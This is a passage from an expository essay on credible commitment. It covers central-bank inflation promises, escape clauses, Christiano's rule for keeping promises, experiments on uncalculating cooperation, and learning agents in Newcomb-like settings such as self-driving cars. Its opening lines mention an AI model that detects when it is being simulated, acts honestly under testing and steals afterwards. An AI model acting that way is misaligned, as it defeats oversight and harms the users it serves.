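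Kovařík and colleagues point out that the company might hand over fake code or change the code after the check. The assistant might also be able to tell when it is being simulated. It could then behave honestly whenever the saver's programmer runs it and steal once it has the saver's money, and no number of checks would detect this.

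## The central bank that promises low inflation

A central bank can publish its policy and then abandon it once people have acted on it. The bank controls inflation, the rate at which prices rise, through the country's money supply. Suppose it promises zero inflation, and workers and firms sign wage contracts for the coming year on that basis. The bank can now gain by breaking its promise, because if prices rise while wages stay fixed, firms earn more for their products and hire more people. But if workers expect this, they ask for higher wages in advance, and the country gets the inflation without the extra jobs.

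Economists call this problem time inconsistency. A plan that is best when a government makes it may no longer be best when the time comes to carry it out, even if nothing unexpected has happened. Kydland and Prescott showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) that the problem can arise even when a government wants exactly what its citizens want and knows the effects of everything it does.

### Flood plains and patents

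In one of their examples, a government would prefer that nobody build houses on a flood plain. If people were sure that it would never build dams and levees there, they would live elsewhere. But once the houses exist, protecting them is worth the expense. People know this, so they build houses there, and the army's engineers then build the dams and levees.

Patents raise the same problem. Once someone has invented a product, the public gains most if anyone may make it, so the government's best choice at that point is to refuse the patent. But people would invent little if they expected the government to reason this way. Kydland and Prescott note that hardly anyone would seriously propose this policy for patents, yet economists routinely gave the equivalent advice about inflation and unemployment.

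In both examples the government judges each act separately and treats what people have already done as fixed, as the causal decision theorist does at the cash machine. Its mistake is to ignore that people chose where to build, or whether to invent, by predicting what the government would do. For the argument to hold, people need only some idea of how policy will respond to circumstances.

Kydland and Prescott also simulated a government that learns from experience. It estimates how firms' investment responds to a tax credit, then sets the credit that would be best if firms kept responding in the same way. Firms anticipate the new policy and invest differently, so the estimate goes out of date and the government must estimate again. In one simulation the economy improved for two rounds, deteriorated after the third and settled into a state clearly worse than if the government had left the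 credit alone. In another it never settled, and its swings grew with every round. The process did settle in most of these invented economies, but Kydland and Prescott could always find a simple rule that did better.

### The price of a surprise

Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, put the inflation problem into a formula. If inflation is π and the public expected πᵉ, the cost to the country in that period is

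(a/2)π² − b(π − πᵉ).

The first term is the harm done by inflation, which grows faster and faster as inflation rises. The second is the benefit of surprise, which becomes a loss if inflation turns out lower than expected. The numbers a and b say how much each matters. With a = b = 1, the costs are as follows, and lower is better:

| | Bank keeps inflation at 0 | Bank raises inflation to 1 |
|---|---|---|
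| **Public expects 0** | 0 | −0.5 |
| **Public expects 1** | 1 | 0.5 |

One unit of inflation might stand for 10 percent a year. Whatever the public expects, the bank lowers the cost by 0.5 if it chooses inflation of 1 instead of 0. It would not go higher, because beyond b/a, which is 1 here, the extra harm exceeds the extra benefit. The public can work this out, so it expects 1, and the cost is 0.5. If the bank could bind itself to zero inflation, the cost would be 0. The cost would fall to −0.5 only if people believed a promise of zero inflation and the bank then broke it by choosing 1.

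As in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the choice that is better in every case leads to a worse result. But here only the bank is tempted to break its word, and it does so for the public's benefit. The public wants only to forecast inflation correctly. In this model, surprise inflation helps everyone by raising employment, which taxes and unemployment benefits have pushed below the level people would like. It also reduces the real value of government debt, so the government can collect less in taxes. Barro and Gordon estimated that in 1981, when the United States owed about $1 trillion, each 1 percent of surprise inflation was worth some $10 billion to the government. Lenders who expect such surprises demand higher interest.

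The bank's loss rises gradually as the public's belief in its promise falls. *An Investigation of the Gains from Commitment in Monetary Policy* (Schaumburg and Tambalotti, 2003) models a bank that abandons its plan with a fixed probability each period. Suppose, in Barro and Gordon's model, that the bank promises zero inflation and breaks the promise with probability r, and that the public knows r. Expected inflation is then r, surprises cancel out on average, and the average loss is r/2. A bank that keeps its promise nine times in ten has an average loss of 0.05.

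### How much one period of lost trust can enforce

Barro and Gordon next asked whether a bank's reputation could replace a binding rule. The bank announces an inflation rate, and the public believes it if inflation in the previous period matched what people expected. Otherwise, people expect inflation of b/a for one period and then trust the bank again.

Suppose the bank announces zero inflation. Cheating gains it 0.5 now but raises its loss in the next period from 0 to 0.5. The bank discounts that later loss by a factor q below 1 (the δ of the earlier cases), so the punishment is only 0.5q. The gain is always larger, so nobody would believe the announcement.

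A less ambitious promise is easier to keep. If the announced rate is π, the gain from cheating is (a/2)(b/a − π)², which shrinks quickly as π rises towards b/a. The punishment is q(a/2)[(b/a)² − π²], which shrinks more slowly at first. The bank keeps its promise if the punishment is at least as large as the gain. For any π below b/a, dividing both by (a/2)(b/a − π) turns this condition into

b/a − π ≤ q(b/a + π), which means π ≥ (b/a)(1 − q)/(1 + q).

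The right-hand side is the lowest inflation rate that the bank can credibly promise. With a = b = 1:

| Discount factor q | Lowest credible inflation | Cost per period |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.056 |
| 0.7 | 0.18 | 0.016 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.001 |

If one unit of inflation is 10 percent, a bank with q = 0.9 can credibly promise inflation of about half a percent but not zero. Barro and Gordon expected governments to care less about the future during wars, which would lower q and raise inflation. If the final period were known, the bank could not credibly promise low inflation in any period, by the same backward induction as in Selten's chain store game.

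The result depends heavily on how long the public stays suspicious. If it withheld trust for two periods, the punishment for abandoning zero inflation would be 0.5(q + q²), and zero would be credible whenever q is above about 0.62. In this model the public never has to carry out the punishment, so a longer one always looks better. Barro and Gordon point out that this changes if the bank controls inflation imperfectly. An honest bank would then sometimes miss its target by accident and lose the public's trust, so the best punishment would probably be limited in length. They had no satisfactory way to say which length a real public would choose.

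The public in this model also punishes a small breach as severely as a large one. If the bank raised inflation slightly to learn how the economy would react, it would lose about 0.45 at q = 0.9, the same as for cheating outright. The bank loses far less from experiments that the public knows about in advance. If the public knows that the bank will set inflation at 0.1 instead of 0 in one randomly chosen period out of ten, the average loss is only 0.0005.

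### Exceptions written into the policy

A rule of zero inflation in every period may be too rigid, because surprise inflation is worth more at some times than at others. A policy can allow for this without the central bank deciding case by case. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* explains that a rule may require the same action in all circumstances, such as "no flood relief, period", or may set different responses in advance for different circumstances.

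Barro and Gordon studied a version in which b varies and the bank sees its value only after people have formed their expectations. Suppose that a = 1 and that b is 0.5 in good years and 1.5 in bad ones, with each equally likely. Their formula then gives these results:

| Policy | Inflation in good years | Inflation in bad years | Public expects | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank always chooses freely | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.375 |
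| Zero, but free choice in bad years | 0 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| Always zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Zero, but 0.5 in bad years | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.06 |
| Best possible rule | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.125 |

Letting the bank set inflation freely in bad years does harm here because people cannot tell beforehand which years will be bad. They expect inflation of 0.75 every year and set wages accordingly, so in good years wages are too high and employment suffers. A limited exception does better than none. The best rule offsets its exceptions by having prices fall in good years, which keeps expected inflation at zero. Barro and Gordon describe this as biting the bullet, since the bank deliberately causes a mild recession to keep the power to surprise people when it matters most. Losing trust for one period is not enough to enforce this rule either, because the bank would gain 0.5 by ignoring it in any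 year.

Rare exceptions do less damage to expectations. If only one year in ten is bad, a bank that keeps inflation at zero in other years but chooses freely in bad ones lowers its average loss to about −0.02, slightly better than under a rule with no exceptions. Economists call such an exception an escape clause.

Flood and Isard (1988), in *Monetary Policy Strategies*, argue for leaving the bank free to choose in emergencies because nobody can list the emergencies beforehand. They mention wars, oil shocks and financial panics. When share prices collapsed in October 1987, most experts agreed that central banks should add money to the economy at first, but nobody could say with confidence how much of it to leave there afterwards. Flood and Isard propose a simple rule for normal times, which the bank overrides only when a shock is large.

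In their model, the best policy depends on how far the bank would like to push output above its usual level, relative to the largest possible shock. Suppose that desired increase is half the size of the largest shock, shocks of every size are equally likely, and society cares equally about output and prices. The expected loss is then 0.67 if the bank always chooses freely, 0.58 if it always follows the rule, and 0.52 with the best escape clause, under which it follows the rule 62 percent of the time. If the desired increase is at least as large as the largest shock, always following the rule is best.

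### Checking the excuse or charging for it

An escape clause creates a new temptation to claim an emergency in a good year. In the example where one year in ten is bad, a false claim gains the bank 0.125. If the public can see that the year was good, it can treat the claim as a broken promise and expect high inflation the following year. At q = 0.9, the bank would then lose about 0.14, so it has just enough reason to be honest.

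If the public cannot tell good years from bad ones, it has no reason to doubt any single claim that a year is bad. The bank then uses the clause every year, people come to expect this, and the average loss rises to 0.135. The economist Matthew Canzoneri pointed out in 1985 that central banks often have information that nobody else can verify.

The alternative is to penalize the bank for using the clause. The bank gains 0.125 by using it in a good year and 1.125 in a bad one, so a penalty of 0.5 would deter it only in good years. The bank's willingness to accept the penalty would show that the emergency was real, so the public would not need to check. Flood and Isard suggest penalties such as smaller bonuses for the bankers or long questioning by elected officials. A US bill along these lines, the Fed Oversight Reform and Modernization Act of 2015, failed to pass. According to the Cato Institute,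 it would have required the Federal Reserve to set a policy rule and to explain itself publicly to Congress whenever it suspended the rule.

The penalty has to fall on the policymaker, not the country. If the country bore the penalty of 0.5 in one year out of ten, it would add 0.05 to the average loss and more than cancel the benefit of the clause. *Destabilizing Effects of Exchange-Rate Escape Clauses* (Obstfeld, 1991) gives an example of a suitable penalty, a salary cut with the money going to the government's budget.

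Obstfeld also found that even the right penalty may fail. He considers a government that fixes the value of its currency against a foreign one and pays a political price if it devalues. The gain from devaluing grows with the square of the sum of the country's usual shortfall in employment, the current shock and the devaluation that people already expect. If the shortfall is 1 and there is no shock, the gain is 1 when nobody expects a devaluation and 4 when people expect one of size 1. With a penalty of 2, the government therefore devalues only if people expect it to. The same penalty can support both a good equilibrium and a bad one, and the bad one can be much worse than fixing the currency permanently.

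Italy seemed to Obstfeld to be in this position in the late 1980s. It belonged to the European Monetary System, in which countries fixed their exchange rates but could adjust them. In 1989 Italy's labour costs per unit of output rose by 6.3 percent, compared with an average of 2.6 percent in the European Community. Its unemployment rate was 12 percent, compared with the Community's 9.6 percent. These figures are consistent with people setting wages in expectation of a devaluation that had not happened. But Obstfeld acknowledges that Italy's large public debt may also have weakened confidence.

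### Different audiences for different promises

Whether the public can check an excuse depends on who is paying attention. Lohmann (2003), in *Why Do Institutions Matter?*, argues that a monetary promise binds a government only if some audience would notice a breach and could punish the government for it. Voters can impose the heaviest punishment, but most will not follow a complicated explanation. After German unification, the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, set its policy to suit conditions at home. France had tied the franc to the mark and might have had good economic reasons to break the link, but Lohmann thinks French voters would still have seen this as a failure.

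Specialists such as union negotiators, bankers and academic economists have less power to punish, but they can tell a good excuse from a bad one. From 1973 the Bundesbank announced a money supply target every year. It regularly missed the target and explained why to these specialists, and Lohmann reports that its reputation did not suffer.

A government can also get some flexibility by choosing the right person to run the bank. In Lohmann's 1992 model, it appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does, but it can override or dismiss the banker if it accepts some political damage. The banker keeps inflation low in normal times and, after extreme shocks, gives the government just enough of what it wants to avoid dismissal. The government therefore gets flexibility in extreme cases without having to use its power and suffer the political damage.

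Lohmann's theory is hard to test on cases like these. She suggests that the International Monetary Fund's poor record of getting borrowing countries to keep their promises might reflect either healthy flexibility or the lack of an effective audience. Because the theory fits both explanations, the record gives it little support. People may have forgiven the Bundesbank's missed targets because they never took the targets seriously, so that case is ambiguous too.

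### Independence and inflation

Many countries have tried to make low inflation credible by giving the central bank legal independence from the government. *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers, 1993) compared 16 industrial countries from 1955 to 1988. Germany and Switzerland had the most independent central banks and average inflation of about 3 percent a year. New Zealand and Spain had the least independent and averaged about 8 percent. Independence had no clear relation to growth or unemployment, which fits Barro and Gordon's claim that a country gains nothing from inflation that everyone expects.

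Such a comparison of 16 countries cannot show that independence lowered inflation. The economist Adam Posen argued in 1993 that independence does not lower inflation. In his view, countries where the financial industry strongly opposes inflation tend to have both low inflation and an independent central bank, and the law has little effect without the industry's support. The measures of independence are also open to question, because they score legal independence, and a legally independent bank may still do what the government wants.

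Ana Carolina Garriga and Cesar Rodriguez (2020), in *More effective than we thought*, studied up to 118 developing countries between 1980 and 2013. Inflation was lower where the law gave the central bank more independence, and this relationship was stronger in more democratic countries. This is consistent with Lohmann's view that mature democracies have more people able to notice and punish a broken promise. The study covers many more countries than the 1993 comparison, but governments still chose their own laws, so those already determined to reduce inflation may have been the ones that made their central banks independent.

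## The person deciding whether to break a promise

Most promises between friends aren't backed by a contract or official penalty. Someone deciding whether to break one may find that breaking it would do slightly more good than keeping it. This is awkward for consequentialists, who hold that the right act is the one with the best outcome. If everyone knows that a consequentialist will break her promises whenever that does a little more good, they have little reason to rely on them.

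In 2016 Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who had worked with Barasz on FairBot, proposed a rule for this problem. He weighs the consequences of each option as usual, except that he pretends choosing an option makes everyone know he is the kind of person who chooses it. If he is thinking of breaking a promise to a friend, he considers how much worse things would be if the friend had known that he would break it in these circumstances.

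Suppose Clara borrows a friend's van to deliver food for a charity and promises to return it on Sunday night. The weekend's deliveries do 200 points of good. On Sunday she realises that another day of deliveries would do 50 more, while her friend would lose 30 by going without his van on Monday.

| | Return the van on Sunday | Keep it until Monday |
|---|---|---|
| **As an act** | 200 | 220 |
| **As a visible policy** | 200 | 0 |

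Keeping the van is 20 points better as a single act but much worse as a visible policy, because the friend would not have lent it if he had known she would keep it. The friend has already lent the van, but Christiano makes such decisions as if he did not yet know whether the other person would trust him.

This resembles the functional decision theorist's reasoning at the cash machine, but Christiano thinks much of the case for the rule rests on ordinary causal effects. People form expectations from their past dealings with someone, their dealings with similar people, and the person's reputation, and Clara's choice affects all of these. People also read her character and reason about how she decides, and some of that supports the rule only for someone who rejects causal decision theory.

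### What the rule still permits

The rule permits breaking some promises. Suppose Clara keeps the van to drive a sick neighbour to hospital, which does 1,000 points of good and still does her friend 30 points of harm. He would have lent her the van even if he had known she would do this, so the exception easily satisfies the rule.

Other cases fall in between. Suppose knowing about an exception would make the friend refuse the loan with probability d, and the exception has a net benefit of g points. The visible policy is then worth (1 − d)(200 + g), which is more than 200 if d is below g/(200 + g). This limit is 9 percent for the extra deliveries and 83 percent for the hospital trip. But under the rule, Clara imagines that everyone knows. If ten other friends were about to make her similar loans and would react the same way, the limits would fall to 0.9 percent and 31 percent.

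Christiano will probably lie too if someone asks him a question and refusing to answer would reveal what he wants to keep private. He also does not follow the rule in every case. A country known to answer any invasion with massive retaliation might never have to retaliate, but he says he would not bomb Moscow because someone had invaded Latvia. He calls his simple statement of the rule an approximation.

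Christiano (2013), in *Consequentialist-recommendation consequentialism*, had earlier applied a similar idea to a whole moral theory. The theory recommends whichever action would have the best consequences if the theory recommended it. Suppose a friend has told a secret to someone who follows this theory, and passing it on would now do some good. If the theory recommended passing it on, the friend would not have shared the secret, so the theory recommends keeping it.

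Christiano argues that this theory cannot defeat itself, because by definition any other recommendation would have had worse consequences. A causal decision theorist could still object, as in the cash machine case, that this argument gives a follower who already knows the secret no reason to keep it.

### When the observers are hostile

The blogger Ben Hoffman, in *Taking integrity literally*, thinks the 2016 rule is on the right track but makes integrity depend too much on other people's expectations. He considers someone hiding Anne Frank's family from the Nazis. Under a literal reading of the rule, that person should imagine that everyone knows about the hiding place, which would make it useless.

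Christiano replied that she need only imagine her neighbours knowing that she would act subversively if she were a dissident, not that she is one. Hoffman answered that even this is dangerous to reveal under such a regime, because groups that demand conformity punish people who seem to think for themselves, including those who agree with the group. He concluded that a person whose integrity rests on what others would think will give up her principles as soon as a violent enough gang demands it.

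Hoffman thinks the neighbours' disappointment should have little or no moral weight. He suspects the solution is to separate the parts of a relationship in which people try to inform each other from those in which they try to conceal things. That would resolve both the case of the van and the case of the hiding place. But someone who wants to break a promise has a motive to see the other person as an adversary. Hoffman thinks people judge such things badly on the spot, so he favours settled principles.

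Hoffman uses the same reasoning to defend part of Kant's claim that it is wrong to lie even to a murderer who asks where his intended victim is hiding. People can train their habits more efficiently than they can optimise each act, so someone who lives among mostly honest people does well to train a habit of telling the truth. If the murderer comes to her door, she can shout, fight or slam it shut. Hoffman does not object to her lying if a lie occurs to her, but he thinks she should not train herself to lie easily.

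Applying Christiano's rule also requires an honest forecast of how others would react, which wishful thinking can distort. Christiano has suggested that people who are running late underestimate how late they will be, because they would rather have others blame bad luck than bad planning. Hoffman used to do this, but he improved by imagining how the journey would go without leaning towards the answer he wanted. He now often arrives earlier than his revised estimate. Clara needs the same care when she asks whether her friend would have lent the van anyway.

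### Exceptions that nobody discovers

Clara could also keep the van and claim that it had broken down. If her friend believed her, the charity would get its extra deliveries and his trust would survive. Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian utilitarian, accepted this kind of reasoning in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874). He held that secrecy can make an otherwise wrong act right, and added that people should keep this opinion fairly secret too.

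Kant had rejected such secrecy in *Perpetual Peace* (1795), arguing that an action affecting other people's rights is unjust if its principle is incompatible with being made public. John Rawls similarly required in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that people be able to accept principles of justice while knowing that everyone else accepts them too. Philosophers call this a publicity requirement. Christiano's rule is weaker, because it allows a large enough benefit to outweigh the harm of exposure.

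Bernard Williams mocked Sidgwick's view as "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of colonial governors, because it seems to suit an elite that knows the true theory and rules people who do not. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer defended Sidgwick in 2010. They argue that because secrecy can change an act's consequences, a consequentialist has to accept that it can also change whether the act is right. They add that a consequentialist can explain why people disapprove of secret exceptions without conceding that those exceptions are wrong.

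Their argument works for a lie that is undetectable. But Clara's friend can react to her doctrine even if he cannot detect her lies. Suppose the van breaks down on one weekend in 20, and he knows that she would invent a breakdown on two others. Two thirds of her reports would then be false, so he would have reason to doubt her even when she was telling the truth. Sidgwick's followers therefore have to hide their doctrine as well as their exceptions, which is difficult for anyone who defends the doctrine in print.

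Christiano also doubts that a low risk of discovery does much to reduce the expected loss from breaking a promise. If Clara has a 50 percent chance of being found out and would then lose 40 points' worth of trust, her expected loss is 20 points. It is also 20 if the chance is 5 percent and she would lose 400. Christiano gives several reasons why the loss of trust may be greater when discovery is less likely. Deterring a breach that is rarely discovered takes a heavier penalty. An observer who catches few such breaches learns more from each one. People also tend to think that what someone does when unlikely to be caught reveals their real character. These reasons apply unless there is no chance that anyone will find out or infer anything, which he thinks is very rare.

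### Adopting a real constraint

People may be suspicious of someone who maintains integrity for its benefits. For example, suppose two surgeons work in a city that is short of organs for transplant, and neither would kill a patient to save several others. One finds the idea unthinkable, while the other has concluded that the risk of discovery is too high. Most people would probably prefer the first as their surgeon, because the second might one day decide, perhaps correctly, that nobody would find out.

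Gambetta and Przepiorka (2014), in *Natural and Strategic Generosity as Signals of Trustworthiness*, found a similar suspicion in the laboratory. Participants first chose between a generous and a mean way of splitting money. Only some knew at that point that a game of trust would follow and that their choice might matter in it. Generosity won less trust when it might have been strategic, because the person had known about the later game, or when the person might have been lying about having been generous. Participants who had been mean lied about it when they could, and then proved untrustworthy.

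One response is for consequentialists to change themselves so that in some matters they really have side constraints, meaning limits on what they will do no matter how good the results would be. The change must be hard to reverse, or others will expect them to undo it when the stakes are high. This is close to what Parfit called rational irrationality.

Whether a constraint is worthwhile depends on what it forbids. Suppose people lend Clara a van 90 percent of the time if she has a real constraint against returning it late, but only 80 percent of the time if she weighs each case. Each loan is worth 200 to her, and on one loan in ten she could gain another 20 by keeping the van late to make extra deliveries. She can then expect 0.9 × 200 = 180 with the constraint and 0.8 × 202 = 162 without it. If the reason for keeping the van is instead a hospital trip, which is worth far more to her, she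 can expect 238 without the constraint and still only 180 with it, so a constraint that forbids such trips would be a mistake.

A constraint that allows for emergencies works only if observers can recognise an emergency, as with the central bank's escape clause. *Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules* (Lie-Panis, Fitouchi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two roommates. If they agree to clean unless they are overwhelmed with work, a lazy one can pretend to be overwhelmed. With a fixed rota, anyone who misses their day has plainly failed to cooperate.

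In the model, people first decide whether to contribute to a shared task, and some face real hardship that makes contributing wasteful. Those who shirk without hardship have some chance of seeming to have a good excuse. Others then decide whom to trust. People differ in patience, and only the more patient ones repay trust. Under a rigid norm, people trust only those who contributed, while under a flexible norm they also trust those who seem to have a good excuse.

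Suppose that trusting someone costs 1 and brings back 2.5 if they repay it, so that it is worthwhile if at least 40 percent do. Contributing costs 0.5 normally and 2 in hardship, one person in five faces hardship, and discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The model then gives these results:

| False excuses that succeed | People with accepted excuses who repay trust | Flexible norm |
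|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | works |
| 30% | 45% | works |
| 45% | 36% | fails |

The rigid norm works in all three cases, but it leads some people to contribute even when they lose more than everyone else gains. Lie-Panis and colleagues therefore expect flexible rules among family and friends, or for visible problems such as injuries, and rigid rules among strangers. They don't test this with new data, and in their model excuses matter only in the first interaction.

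### Cooperating without looking

Christiano's rule still involves calculation, and people may trust someone less for calculating. A colleague who agrees at once to proofread a paper makes a better impression than one who first asks how long it is. In *Cooperate without looking*, Moshe Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak (2015) explain this reaction with a repeated game between two players.

In each round the first player receives a sealed envelope that states how much she would gain by defecting. This temptation is low with probability p and high otherwise. She decides whether to open the envelope, and then whether to cooperate. The second player sees both choices and either leaves or stays. If he stays, there is another round with probability w.

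If she cooperates, she gets a and he gets b. If she defects, he gets a negative payoff d, and she gets L when the temptation is low or H when it is high, where H > L > a. In the model, pb + (1 − p)d is below 0, so he would rather leave than stay with someone who defects whenever the temptation is high.

Suppose first that he leaves if she ever opens an envelope. By always cooperating without looking, she earns a in every round, or a/(1 − w) in total. If she looks, the relationship is over anyway, so she may as well defect and take whatever the envelope offers. Cooperating without looking is therefore an equilibrium if

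a/(1 − w) ≥ pL + (1 − p)H.

Now suppose that he doesn't mind her looking and leaves only if she defects. She can then wait for a high temptation before defecting, so she keeps cooperating only if

a/(1 − w) ≥ H.

The first condition depends on the average temptation and the second on the largest. If a = 1, w = 0.9, p = 0.9, L = 3 and H = 20, the relationship is worth 10 to her and the average temptation is 4.7, so she does well to cooperate without looking. A player who looks will defect when the temptation is 20. If b = 1 and d = −20, the second player loses an average of 1.1 per round with a partner who looks, so he has good reason to care whether she does.

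If she opened one envelope out of curiosity and then cooperated anyway, he would leave, and she would earn 1 instead of 10. He has no reason to mind her looking if the high temptation is below 10, because she would then resist it. He also has no reason to mind if he loses less than 9 from a defection, because he would gain from the relationship even if she sometimes defected.

There is always another equilibrium, in which she defects and he leaves. Moshe Hoffman and colleagues also simulated populations that started with random mixes of strategies, where more successful strategies spread. Many settled on cooperating without looking when the conditions above allowed it, so people don't have to reason through the model to behave as it predicts. *Cooperate without Looking in a Non-Repeated Game* (Hilbe, Hoffman and Nowak, 2015) makes a similar argument for players who meet only once.

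The model assumes that nobody can look without others noticing. Frank's theory of emotional commitment made a stronger assumption, that someone in love today cannot leave tomorrow. Moshe Hoffman and colleagues think their own assumption is more realistic, because people often give themselves away by hesitating or asking questions. But a person who could calculate privately and answer at once would be trusted and still be able to defect.

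### Experiments on calculation and trust

Jim Everett, David Pizarro and Molly Crockett tested a related idea in 2016 using moral dilemmas, such as whether to push one man off a footbridge to save five. Across five studies, participants preferred people who refused to sacrifice one person to save more people, considered them more trustworthy, and trusted them more in games with money. This supports the intuition about the two surgeons. But someone who refuses to push the man may seem kinder as well as more bound by rules, so the preference may not come from a distrust of calculation.

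In one experiment in *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness* (Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2016), participants could find out exactly what cooperating would cost before they decided. Another experiment measured how long participants spent considering the cost. In both, participants were more likely to cooperate without calculating when others could see how they decided. Those who did so won more trust than people who calculated before cooperating, and they were also more trustworthy.

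A later attempt to repeat this work failed. Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, reran 26 online experiments with samples that averaged three and a half times the original size. Only 14 again produced a statistically significant effect in the same direction. FORRT's *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists the study by Jordan and colleagues among the failures. Holzmeister and colleagues tested only one finding from each paper, so the failure does not necessarily extend to Jordan and colleagues' other findings.

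Another large study supports part of the original claim. Engeler and Raihani (2024), in *Acting without considering personal costs signals trustworthiness in helpers but not punishers*, recruited 1,306 pairs of people for each of five experiments. In the first, one person in each pair had 10 pence and could spend part of it to give 15 pence to someone who had been cheated. They didn't know the price but could check it before deciding. The other person then chose how much money to entrust to the first person. The experimenters tripled this amount, and the first person decided how much to give back.

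Among potential helpers, 78 percent checked the price of helping when their partner could not see whether they checked, and 69 percent did when the partner could. Engeler and Raihani conclude that helping without checking signals trustworthiness, but they found only mixed evidence that partners trusted such helpers more. People therefore seem to expect a reward for helping without checking, but they may not always get it.

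In a second experiment, participants could pay to punish the cheat instead of helping the victim. Again, fewer checked the price when observed, but those who punished without checking were no more trustworthy than those who checked. The sums in these experiments were tiny, and the participants were strangers who met only online. In the envelope model, looking matters when an occasional temptation is large enough to end a valuable relationship, and an experiment with a 10-pence stake cannot reproduce those conditions.

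## The learning agent whose exploration is predicted

In most of the earlier cases, the agent knew what each option would lead to. A learning agent has to find out by trying them, and its trials can mislead it if others respond to what they expect it to do. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car that chooses at random each day between a careful and a more aggressive style. Other drivers don't know which style it is using, so they treat it the same way every day. On careful days the car has fewer accidents and takes slightly longer to arrive, so careful driving looks better.

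Suppose the manufacturer then puts thousands of careful cars on the road. Other drivers read about them or meet them often, learn that they rarely take risks, and start cutting them off. Journeys take much longer than they did in the trial, and some of the safety benefit disappears. The manufacturer needed to know how careful driving works once other drivers expect it, but the trial was run before they did.

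### Do people bully careful cars?

Bell and colleagues write that human drivers do bully timid cars, but the sources they cite give only limited support. MIT Technology Review's *Humans Will Bully Mild-Mannered Autonomous Cars* (2016) was mainly a warning that people could take advantage of a car that always stops. Liu, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Ready to bully automated vehicles on public roads?*, mention that people have bullied test vehicles, but they are unsure whether these were isolated incidents. Their own data come from a survey in which 998 drivers in China and South Korea reported a greater intention to bully automated vehicles than to bully human drivers, and people don't always do what they say they would in a survey.

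Newer reports come from cities where Waymo, a company owned by Alphabet, runs driverless taxis. In InsideEVs' *Austin Woman Says She Regularly Cuts Off Waymos. It's Not Just Her*, a driver says she goes first at stop signs even when it isn't her turn, because she knows the Waymo will stop. SFist's *What Happens When the Waymo You're Riding In Gets Attacked* (2026) describes a man who punched the windows of a Waymo for six minutes with three passengers inside. The software keeps the car still when a person is too close, so the car drove off only after he stepped away.

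Waymo has since made its cars drive more assertively. *Waymo's driving style takes a turn towards more aggressive* (electrive, 2025) reports that the cars used to hesitate when merging and could wait for minutes behind a badly parked vehicle, but that passengers now find them far more assertive. *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Human Progress), an extract from a Wall Street Journal article, quotes a Waymo manager who says the company needed "confidently assertive" cars to expand in San Francisco. He mentions busy streets and the disruption that passive cars cause, but not drivers bullying the cars, so the change is only weak evidence that other drivers' expectations were the problem.

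These anecdotes show that some people exploit a car they know to be careful, but not how often. Exploitation hasn't eliminated the safety benefit. According to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that Waymos had 68 percent fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in four American cities. The study can't show how much safer the cars would be if nobody exploited them.

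### Newcomb's problem

Bell and colleagues see the car as a version of Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent can take only an opaque box ("one-boxing") or also take a transparent box that contains $1,000 ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected the agent to one-box, and nothing if it expected two-boxing. Two-boxing yields $1,000 more whatever the opaque box contains, but agents whom the predictor expects to one-box usually leave with $1,000,000. Causal decision theory recommends two-boxing, while evidential and functional decision theory recommend one-boxing.

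In the version that Bell and colleagues study, the transparent box holds 5 points and the opaque box holds 10 or nothing. The agent one-boxes with probability p. The predictor knows p but not what the agent will do on a particular occasion, and fills the opaque box with probability p. One-boxing therefore yields 10p on average, and two-boxing yields 5 + 10p. Weighting each by how often the agent does it gives the value of the policy:

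p × 10p + (1 − p)(5 + 10p) = 5 + 5p.

| Chance of one-boxing (p) | One-boxing yields | Two-boxing yields | Policy is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 14 | 9.5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Two-boxing is always better by 5 points, yet the best policy is never to two-box. Careful driving is the car's equivalent of two-boxing. It is the better choice on any given day, but the car is worse off every day if it has a reputation for driving carefully.

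The table also shows that a predictor trusts an agent less if it knows the agent explores. Suppose an agent that otherwise always one-boxes tries two-boxing with a small probability ε, and the predictor knows this. The trials gain the agent 5ε on average. But the predictor now leaves the opaque box empty with probability ε every time, even when the agent one-boxes, which loses the agent 10ε on average. With ε = 0.1, the agent gains 0.5 and loses 1, so it averages 9.5 instead of 10. If the predictor didn't know about the trials, the box would always be full and the agent would average 10.5.

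The agent also draws the wrong conclusion from its trials. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and comes to favour those that brought higher rewards. A value-based learner does this by estimating what each action yields. If such an agent started as a one-boxer that explores 10 percent of the time, it would find that one-boxing yields 9 and two-boxing yields 14. It would then switch to two-boxing and one-box only as an experiment. The yields would fall to 1 for one-boxing and 6 for two-boxing. Two-boxing would still look better, even though the agent's average reward would have dropped from 9.5 to 5.5.

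This happens because the predictor knows how often the agent explores but not when. If it could instead forecast each choice separately with 90 percent accuracy, one-boxing would yield 9 on average and two-boxing 6, so the agent would learn to one-box. Bell and colleagues consider their version more realistic for AI, because someone who reads a program's code may learn the odds of each action but not which one the program will take next.

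### What a learner can settle on

Theorists usually model reinforcement learning as a Markov decision process, in which the reward and the next situation depend only on the current situation and the action taken. Bell and colleagues define a Newcomblike decision process, in which both can also depend directly on the agent's policy. Unlike a game-theoretic model, theirs doesn't require the other parties to respond rationally. This makes it suitable for modelling traffic, since most people probably don't reason rationally about rare but serious events such as crashes.

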